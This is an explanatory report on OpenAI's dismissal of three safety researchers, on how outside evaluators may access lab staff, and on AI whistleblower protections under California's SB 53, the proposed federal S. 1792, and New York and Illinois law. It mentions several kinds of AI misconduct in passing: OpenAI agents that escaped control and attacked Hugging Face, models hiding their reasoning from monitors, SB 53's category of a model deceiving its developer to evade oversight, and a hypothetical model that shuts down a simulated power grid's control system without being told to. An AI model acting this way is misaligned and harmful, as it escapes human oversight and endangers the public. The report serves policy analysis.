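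His colleague Mikita Balesni was also in touch with Greenblatt about a different matter. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a chance to notice when a model is planning to misbehave. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal for labs to avoid designs that would hide this reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel with two dozen members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got OpenAI's authorisation to talk to Greenblatt about it, and then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

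The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, was best known for a different campaign, to slow the most advanced AI development so that safety research can catch up. She coined the term "pacing" for this, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter that used the term.

### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

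METR's report on the incident came out in late August. On September 1 The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the reporting confused. But OpenAI treats the internal designs of its models as some of its most valuable secrets, and within weeks it told staff it was looking for the source. It had another reason to worry about spying, since a man had recently been arrested for allegedly bugging its meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal.

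OpenAI's security team called in several employees, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the three had set those chats to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on October 1.

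All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information.

| | Tomek Korbak | Mikita Balesni | Jasmine Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | How he communicated with METR, and his use of "unsanctioned channels" | He was speaking too much to outside safety organisations | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email |
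| The researcher's answer | Talking to METR was his job | OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets first | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, and had opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |
| OpenAI's public response on the point | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason | The same | It had no problem with the access itself |

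Wang's dismissal is the hardest to explain. She says she had once needed the inbox for work and had asked for her access to end nearly a year earlier. If OpenAI had no problem with the access, it must have objected to something she did with the email or to something else, and it hasn't said which.

The dismissals came at an awkward time for OpenAI. On September 12, Altman had called it a great idea to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, the company published seven principles for their work, including that it should have time to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). At the end of the month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord committing AI companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Koch and two co-authors point out that the dismissals followed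 two days later. The timing looks bad but doesn't establish a motive, because a company that is about to let more outsiders in also has more reason to enforce its rules on what staff tell them.

### The letter of October 8 and OpenAI's reply

On October 8 the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and its internal safety committees. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and did not believe their dealings with outsiders had exceeded the mandates of their jobs. They said that board members and senior executives had known about the contact, and that the researchers themselves were not the source of The Information's article. Until the previous week, OpenAI had encouraged its staff to consult independent safety organisations. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* also quotes their worry that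 public statements about the firings had left former colleagues afraid to speak.

The letter made three recommendations. OpenAI should keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and not use the firings as an excuse to back out. It should preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and it should keep supporting open discussion between its own safety researchers and outside ones. The letter also requested that OpenAI share it widely among staff and state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

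The researchers were blunter about the cause in their own posts and statements. Korbak wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired him because he had spent months warning that it was becoming harder to monitor what AI agents think. He was told the official reason only verbally, with no details of what he had said or when, and a security guard then walked him out of the building, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He later sounded less sure, saying that part of him hoped it had just been a badly run investigation by paranoid people who hadn't slept enough, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal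 chats*.

OpenAI replied on October 9 with a note from its research leaders, which Financial Express published in full. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They stood by the dismissals and did not think a public back-and-forth would help. They said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out, which the company encouraged, and that it would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They accepted the point about monitoring models and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. They also praised the three for their work and their willingness to challenge ideas.

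OpenAI told KJZZ that there had been repeated violations, and that not all of them concerned the outside evaluators. The company also shared a memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations. The memo went to staff the day before the letter became public.

All three said they never received a written explanation of what information they had allegedly mishandled. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them directly with any specific concerns, and predicted that it wouldn't. An employer has good reasons to keep quiet about a dismissal, since describing the information could reveal the secret it is trying to protect and the former employees might sue, but those reasons apply much less to telling the researchers themselves.

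Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. The inquiry began with an apparent leak about a real product, and investigators also questioned employees whom the company did not fire. The three researchers had also criticised OpenAI publicly while they worked there. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had written that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone.

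The reasons OpenAI gave, however, were brief and differed from person to person, and two of the three fired researchers had helped investigate the company's most embarrassing incident. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. He also concedes that the accusation of "mishandling" information could be anything from a pretext to a description of conduct no company could tolerate.

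The facts that would settle the matter are not public:

- what information the three allegedly mishandled, and who received it
- the wording of the policies they allegedly broke
- whether OpenAI had warned any of them after an earlier violation
- whether other staff used Signal with outside researchers and kept their jobs
- exactly what OpenAI authorised Balesni to discuss with Greenblatt
- who spoke to The Information, and whether OpenAI still thinks any of the three were involved

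Without them, an outsider can reasonably suspect retaliation but can't establish it, and can't rule out a serious breach either.

### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit by California

When news of the dismissals broke, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," and promised to send OpenAI a demand for transparency, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Twenty House Democrats signed the resulting letter, dated October 29, as Constantin (2026) reported two days later in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

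The letter contained 11 sets of questions to be answered by November 13. The lawmakers asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this was a firing offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and they wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Clear answers to the first set would resolve much of the dispute, but a letter from individual members of Congress can't compel a company to answer.

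The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report of an earlier warning. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees had told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention the warning when it answered a previous letter from Casar on August 31, and Congress learned of it from the newspaper. If the account is accurate, the two employees raised their concern early and internally, as labs say they want employees to do.

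On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The suit claims unfair competition and public nuisance. It isn't an employment case on behalf of the three researchers, but it bears on why insiders matter. According to Bonta, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has, and that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

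### The new terms for talking to evaluators

Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. On the day of the California lawsuit, however, the company announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators (Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. But it acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October.

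The agreements also specify in more detail when staff may talk to evaluators, though the terms are restrictive. Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team can talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages.

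Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential details, but it can't request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

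An approved employee is now much better protected against a misunderstanding than Korbak was, and the rule on confirmation should stop evaluators from publishing office rumours. But the arrangement is nearly useless to someone who thinks their managers are hiding a problem, because OpenAI would learn of the approach before the evaluator learned what the concern was. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. It also said the industry has no standards for this kind of work yet, and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

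Anthropic set a different default when it gave METR staff "employee-like access" in October, telling its employees that they should share information with METR except in certain categories. Model architectures, the subject of the suspected leak at OpenAI, are one of those categories, so an Anthropic employee who discussed them could also get into trouble. But that employee would at least have a rule to consult, and could assume that any subject it didn't exclude was permitted.

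EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December 4 Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo said this might leave it unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect such actions.

### Authorised work, consultation and leaking

OpenAI decides what its staff may tell outsiders, and in these cases it seems to have decided at least part of what was allowed after the conversations took place. Staff may need separate permission for the person they talk to, the subject and the means of communication. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, and METR had brought in Greenblatt. The company's known objection is to how Korbak communicated.

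Balesni's position was more delicate because he was partly consulting Greenblatt, as an outside expert, on a policy he was promoting at work. Two researchers can discuss why hidden reasoning is dangerous without revealing secrets, but even a one-sentence example drawn from the design of an unreleased model would be a leak. There is no public evidence that this happened. But Greenblatt was a contracted investigator, a campaigner for the proposal and eventually a suspect in the leak inquiry, so he and his contacts at OpenAI could easily have lost track of which role he was in.

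The disappearing messages made this worse. Korbak calls them a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, which is fair for private conversations. But an employer can reasonably want a record of contact with someone who is investigating the company. The employee should want one too, because Korbak and Balesni can't now use deleted messages to show that they leaked nothing.

OpenAI says that its policies on sensitive information were clear, but a policy can clearly make model designs secret without covering whether an employee may use Signal to answer an evaluator's question. The three asked for rules on working with outside organisations so that nobody would have to guess, which suggests that they didn't know of any adequate ones. They had relied on custom, as Aschenbrenner said he had in 2024. Managers can change a custom without announcing it, so an employee may first learn of the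 change in a disciplinary meeting.

No whistleblowing channel appears to have covered the contact with METR or Greenblatt. OpenAI's reporting policy lists internal channels and government agencies but not external evaluators, and SB 53 does not protect disclosures to such evaluators. The federal immunity for trade secrets covers disclosures to lawyers and officials. Korbak's and Balesni's conversations were therefore protected only to the extent that OpenAI had permitted them.

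Inside OpenAI, Korbak argued that METR needed more access, and Balesni took his worries about hidden reasoning to a board member. These are internal reports in the ordinary sense, and the law protects some internal reports. The House Democrats' phrase "apparent whistleblowers" fits them better than it fits the contact with METR, since the researchers deny disclosing anything confidential. A claim that OpenAI fired the researchers for what they said internally would need proof.

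An employee assigned to work with an evaluator would be safer if they had written permission naming the people, subjects and approved channels, and used only those channels, even for trivial messages. An employee who starts to suspect wrongdoing during that work should tell their own lawyer before mentioning it to the evaluator.

### Whether staff have become more afraid to speak

Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that colleagues had said they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. The letter made a similar claim. These claims are evidence of a chilling effect, but they are second-hand, come from people in a dispute with the company, and include no numbers. Mowshowitz noticed that no current OpenAI employees had commented on the case. They may have been frightened or known too little to take a side.

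Wang worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really going on. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, thought the firings would discourage dissent of any kind, and Mowshowitz expected the damage to spread to other labs.

These predictions are plausible even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals. Colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which of their own conversations would get them fired, so the cautious response is to have fewer conversations. OpenAI's promise to forgive good-faith mistakes may reassure some people, though all three researchers say they acted in good faith. Apollo plans to publish two reports from its time inside the company. The reports must state which questions Apollo couldn't assess, and they may show whether employees were willing to talk.

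## Reporting to a public authority

Besides consulting a lawyer, reporting to a public authority is the main way a lab employee in the United States can take a concern outside the company with legal protection. The OpenAI researchers who talked to METR and Ryan Greenblatt had no such protection, but an employee who goes to a state attorney general may, depending on their job, what they report and how much they know.

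Most of the leading American labs have their headquarters in California, where two sections of the Labor Code protect whistleblowers. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports lawbreaking of any kind. Section 1107.1, which SB 53 added, also covers reports of some dangers that break no law, but it protects only certain staff. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for lab staff, quotes the main part of section 1102.5, and FindLaw has the full text of section 1107.1.

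| | Section 1102.5 | Section 1107.1(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking | Any employee | A covered employee of a frontier developer |
| About what | A violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule | A violation of SB 53's rules for developers, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| To whom outside the company | Any government or law enforcement agency, or a public body holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry | The Attorney General or a federal authority |
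| To whom inside the company | Someone with authority over the employee, or an employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation | Someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the issue |
| On what belief | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable cause to believe |

Section 1102.5 also contains two protections that section 1107.1(a) lacks. It applies even if passing on the information is part of the employee's job, and it protects someone whom the employer suspects of having made a report or of being about to make one. The first protection matters to safety staff because, without it, a lab could argue that a tester who told a manager about a dangerous result was only doing their job, not whistleblowing.

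### What SB 53 made illegal

Section 1102.5 predates SB 53, but it was of limited use to people worried about AI because so few laws covered their concerns. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the new violations that employees can report as SB 53's major success.

The rules apply to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An employee of any frontier developer can now report that it:

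- did not publish the required transparency report before releasing a new or substantially modified model
- did not report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it
- did not tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours about an incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

An employee of a large frontier developer can also report that the company failed to publish or follow its safety framework, or that it made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks from its models or how it manages those risks.

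Employees may not know whether the law covers their employer, since labs often keep secret how much computing power they use. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information. That same month, Kodama and Chen also listed Google and Anthropic among the companies subject to Californian and European rules.

Employees may not know whether their lab has reported an incident. They need only reasonable cause to believe that it hasn't, so the lab has a reason to tell its staff when it has reported one.

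### Which dangers count

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as those behind chatbots) will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things, according to FindLaw's text of section 1107:

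- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, or behaves in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm.

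Only covered employees, the staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, can rely on this part of the law. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
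4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth kind can occur before anyone is hurt or loses property. But an employee can be responsible for the risk of such incidents even if none ever happens, so the definition could include many people. The Institute for Law & AI points out that everyone in information security helps prevent the theft of model weights, so they would all be covered employees on a broad reading. A narrow reading would include only members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. The institute considers the broad reading more likely but expects that a court may have to decide.

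### The missing cyberattack test

Suppose an evaluator on the safety team of a large San Francisco lab tests whether a new model will attack computer networks. The evaluator asks the model to fix a fault at a simulated electricity company. The model fails the test by breaking into the control system and shutting it down, which nobody told it to do. The lab then publishes a safety report that lists the cyberattack tests the model passed, leaves out this one and concludes that the model poses no catastrophic risk. The evaluator reports this to the California Attorney General.

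Both statutes should protect the evaluator, who is an employee and whose job is to assess this kind of risk. The safety report is probably misleading about a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids, and both statutes cover disclosures to the Attorney General. The evaluator has seen the test log and the published report, which gives them reasonable cause to believe that the lab broke the law. They would be protected even if they were wrong, as long as the facts they knew supported their belief. For example, a colleague might have discovered a setup error that made the result meaningless.

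The evaluator could also report the danger itself, but that claim would be harder to support than the claim that the document is misleading. They would need to argue that one result in a simulation points to a specific and substantial danger, and that a real attack could harm more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. Showing that the document left out a test mostly requires comparing two documents, although the test must still be relevant to a catastrophic risk.

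Changing one fact can change the result.

**The evaluator is a contractor.** Neither statute protects them, however serious the danger. Labs often use contractors to test their models, so this is a large gap. A contractor who works full time for one lab on a long contract might persuade a court that they are an employee. The federal trade secret immunity would apply if the contractor suspected a violation of law, but the lab could still end their contract.

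Suppose the lab accurately disclosed the failed test and released the model anyway. It may not have broken any law, unless its framework said it would not release a model that failed. The evaluator would still be protected for reporting the danger because they are a covered employee. A colleague who maintains the lab's billing software and read about the test on Slack would not be protected for reporting the same danger.

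**The expected harm is 40 deaths.** If 40 is the most people an attack could kill, the danger is too small to count as a catastrophic risk, unless the attack would also seriously injure at least 11 others or cause more than $1 billion of damage. If 40 is an average, the danger may qualify. For example, a 10% chance of 400 deaths averages 40, but 400 is far above the threshold of 50, and the law sets no minimum probability beyond requiring the risk to be foreseeable and material. If the danger is too small, the omission is also less likely to break the law, because the ban on misleading statements concerns catastrophic risks. The evaluator would then have to find another violation, such as a breach of the lab's framework or of consumer protection law.

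If the evaluator sends the log to an outside scientist, neither statute applies, even if the lab lied and the scientist is better qualified than anyone in the Attorney General's office. If the evaluator then goes to the Attorney General, the law protects that report, but the lab can still punish the evaluator for sending the log to the scientist.

It also matters whether a person directed the attack. The Institute for Law & AI reads the definition as excluding any cyberattack that a human tells a model to carry out, whatever its scale. That reading may be too strict, because a court could find that there was no meaningful human oversight if someone typed one sentence and let the model do the rest. But under the institute's reading, the definition might not cover the danger in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, in which a model needs a little coaxing to attack critical infrastructure.

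### Silencing contracts and the duty to inform staff

A frontier developer may not make or enforce a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report protected by section 1107.1(a). It also may not enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report protected by section 1102.5. Section 1102.5 itself covers other staff. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that it forbids policies that stop employees from blowing the whistle.

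It is unclear whether the word "prevents" covers discouraging a report. The SEC's rule prohibits any action to "impede" a report, which more clearly includes discouragement. A contract that requires employees to get consent before contacting an authority, as OpenAI's allegedly did, would probably count as preventing a report. A contract that lets them report but threatens their equity if they do is harder to classify. Cancelling the equity would probably be retaliation, but the threat alone would keep many employees quiet.

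Labs must also tell covered employees about their rights. They can either keep a notice on display in every workplace, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and have them acknowledge it. Unlike a posted notice, an individual notice is some evidence that the lab considers the recipient covered, because the lab has to decide who its covered employees are before sending it. The lab's view wouldn't bind a court, though.

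### Is the law too narrow?

Princeton researcher Sophie Luskin gave one of the harshest assessments of SB 53 in Tech Policy Press, two weeks after California's governor signed it. Luskin calls the law's definitions unprecedented in whistleblower law and predicts that companies will use every qualification to narrow them in court. She also objects to excluding lawful federal activity, citing nuclear tests in Nevada that were lawful but seriously harmed people's health.

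Luskin also finds the list of recipients unclear. The statute doesn't specify whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal government's. This probably matters little in practice, because covered employees can use the California Attorney General's hotline, and the US Attorney General is a federal authority anyway. The uncertainty over whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority" is a bigger problem. Section 1102.5 protects people who give information to a public body holding an inquiry, which should include a congressional committee, but only if they are reporting lawbreaking.

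The Institute for Law & AI worries most about the reporting threshold. Risks from AI are new and uncertain, so an employee can rarely calculate how many people a model might hurt, and someone who isn't sure that the number exceeds 50 may say nothing. The harm must also come from a single incident, so if a model contributed to hundreds of deaths in separate places over several months, the danger might not be reportable.

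According to the think tank, limiting reports of danger to covered employees should give the Attorney General's office better-informed reports, because the people responsible for these risks are also the best placed to judge them. This is plausible for the cyberattack test, but less so when the safety team is the problem. If its members had agreed to leave out the failed test, the person most likely to object might be an engineer on another team.

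Supporters of narrow terms also want to protect trade secrets, a concern labs raised when they lobbied against whistleblower provisions. Legislators narrowed SB 53 to answer its opponents. They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and tightened various definitions, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, according to the California Legislature's summary, so a competitor can't obtain them that way.

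The need for secrecy is a good reason to limit who can receive a report, but a weaker reason to limit who can make one or to require that a minimum number of people be in danger. A contractor who sends the test log to the Attorney General reveals the same information as an employee would, and a report about a danger to 40 people exposes no more secrets than one about a danger to 60. Allowing more people to report, and about smaller dangers, would put more confidential material in officials' hands and might bring in more reports than a small office could assess. But California already lets every employee report lawbreaking, with no minimum number of victims.

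Advocates of broader laws don't necessarily want more recipients. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a best practice guide published in July, recommend protecting reports to attorneys general, relevant agencies and members of Congress, but not to the general public. They would make the law broader in other ways:

- It would protect reports of any danger to public health, public safety or national security, however it might come about. SB 53's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion is their fallback.
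- It would cover contractors, former employees, job applicants, board members and external evaluators, as well as people who help a whistleblower.
- It would protect reports that employees make as part of their normal duties.
- It would protect people who assist an investigation or refuse an order to break the law.

Ganz and Koch keep the requirement of a reasonable belief, and define it as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe in the same circumstances. This would hold a safety researcher to a higher standard than a receptionist who reported the same document. The guide sets out what a campaigner would want, but it draws on standards from the US Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds and from Transparency International. Ganz and Koch also say that having an agency with the power to act on reports is at least as important as protecting the whistleblowers who make them.

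### What an authority can do with a report

If the evaluator shows that the lab's safety report was misleading, the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so each penalty would be less than 0.2% of that revenue. The lab might worry more about a public finding that it had misled people about a dangerous model.

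If the evaluator reports only a danger, the outcome is much less clear. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. The Office of Emergency Services receives labs' own incident reports but has no clear power to make a lab change its behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. California could therefore protect someone for making a report that no authority can act on.

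Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that this may be too pessimistic. He sued for unfair competition and public nuisance, general claims that don't depend on SB 53's definitions. But he sued after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. A court might be less receptive to a similar claim about a model that has so far attacked only a simulation.

Officials may also lack the expertise to assess a report. An official who received the evaluator's log would need to know whether the simulation was realistic and whether the failure was likely to recur. The Institute for Law & AI therefore wants both the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services to have access to AI specialists. The Attorney General's staff must refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation, but there may not be one for a dangerous AI model.

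Bullock and Arnold recommended in April 2025 that the state set up a secure hotline or office specifically for AI whistleblowers, with procedures for sharing what it learned with decision-makers. They argued that labs would benefit too, because officials would be less likely to leak their secrets. SB 53 uses the general hotline instead. State law doesn't require the channels to the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services to be anonymous or confidential, so an employee who wants to stay anonymous may want to ask a lawyer about making the report on their behalf.

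There is no official count yet of reports by covered employees. Starting on January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must send the governor and the legislature an annual report on those the office has reviewed. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no annual report as filed. The annual report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or a covered employee's confidentiality, and it need not include reports from other employees. The employee outside the safety team who reported a misleading statement might therefore not be counted.

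The public may hear of individual reports only by accident or through a leak, as happened with the 2024 complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The existing federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" but covers only government employees. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether federal law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the government before July 2026 that the company's agents could escape and attack someone.

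Senator Chuck Grassley's bill, S. 1792, would apply a similar standard to private companies. The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect employees and contractors for reporting any of the following, if they reasonably believe that it has occurred:

- a violation of federal law during the development, deployment or use of AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
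- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology.

Whistleblowers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to deal with the problem.

The federal bill's provision on security lapses would be a considerable improvement on SB 53 for anyone worried about stolen model weights. It would let an employee report that the weights were badly protected before anyone had taken them. SB 53 counts a theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or loss of property.

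The provision on danger is slightly narrower than the bill's supporters tend to suggest, because it covers a failure to respond appropriately to a danger, not the danger itself. If the evaluator found the problem on Monday and told a senator on Tuesday, the lab could argue that it hadn't yet had time to respond. An employee would be safer if they raised the problem internally first, or could show that managers already knew about it.

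The bill might also fail to protect external evaluators. It covers individuals whom an employer pays for their work, but a lab that hires a testing organisation pays the organisation, not its staff. If the lab ended the contract because a staff member had gone to a regulator, it isn't clear that the bill would help. Ganz and Koch recommend covering "persons" instead of "individuals", because in federal law a person can be an organisation.

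Sayidali and colleagues consider S. 1792 the strongest of the current proposals. They argue that its standard is not unusually broad, since courts have applied the same wording to government employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe. The comparison with existing law is fair, although Koch, one of the three authors, campaigns for laws like S. 1792.

### Whether Congress will pass it

Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee has jurisdiction over it, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chair in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

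In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But the Senate's July vote to start debating the defence bill was 50–46, short of the 60 votes needed. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* attributes the failure to disputes over Iran and the total budget, not AI. In September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, but it still didn't become law.

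The November elections improved the prospects for AI legislation in general. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). At the start of December lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill, and it is unclear whether the final version will include the whistleblower amendment. If Congress doesn't pass the protections before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to introduce them again.

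Grassley will then be in the minority, but two of the bill's original sponsors, Coons and Brian Schatz, will be in the majority. President Trump is a bigger obstacle. In September he said that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Reuters took this as a sign that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). He might treat a whistleblower bill differently, since it sets no rules for how companies build models. If he vetoed it, Democrats would need Republican votes to reach the two-thirds majority for an override.

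The new majority may make Congress more useful to whistleblowers even without a new law. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, and committees can issue subpoenas, which the House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in October could not do. This makes it more important to know whether Congress is a "federal authority" under SB 53.

### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law already protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. It covers contractors as well as employees, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that it can apply to a danger to a single person. An evaluator in a lab's New York office could therefore have better protection than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco.

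| The evaluator's case | California now | New York now | S. 1792, if Congress passes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator is a contractor | No, unless a court treats them as an employee | Probably | Yes |
| Nothing published was false | Yes, for a covered employee, if the risk is catastrophic | Probably | Yes, if the lab failed to respond to the danger |
| At most 40 people could die | Only if the lab broke the law, or other harm meets the threshold | Probably | Yes, if the lab failed to respond to the danger |
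| The recipient is an outside scientist | No | No | No |

New York has also passed a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, but it gives labs 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days and requires more detailed safety frameworks. Staff in New York will therefore have more violations to report and can report a missed deadline sooner.

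Illinois's general statute, which Bullock and Arnold quote, also protects a worker with a "good faith belief" that an activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. On its face, that standard is easier to meet than California's reasonable cause standard. An Illinois worker who honestly believed a rumour about stolen model weights might qualify where a Californian would not. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI safety, although the leading labs probably employ far fewer people there than in California.

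### Proposals to override state law

Several federal proposals would replace some of these state laws. Even if such a proposal left whistleblower protections alone, it could weaken them by removing the rules that employees report companies for breaking. In the evaluator's case, if a federal law cancelled California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risks without replacing it, the lab's safety report might no longer break any law. The evaluator would then have nothing to report under Section 1102.5, even though that section would still be in force.

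The effect therefore depends on what Congress enacts to replace the state rules. In June 2026 the Republican representative Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft. It contained its own whistleblower protections and would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. They later split it into separate bills.

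One of the resulting bills, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of the most powerful models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept review by independent organisations. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said the Act would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal ones. Because section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law, a Californian employee could still report many of the same failures. It is less clear what would happen to the part of SB 53 that protects reports of danger.

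Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say that Trahan is reworking the bill to override only less strict state laws, and that she may proceed without Obernolte. That version would be much safer for whistleblowers. A March 2026 draft by Republican senator Marsha Blackburn would override state law only where it conflicts with the federal act.

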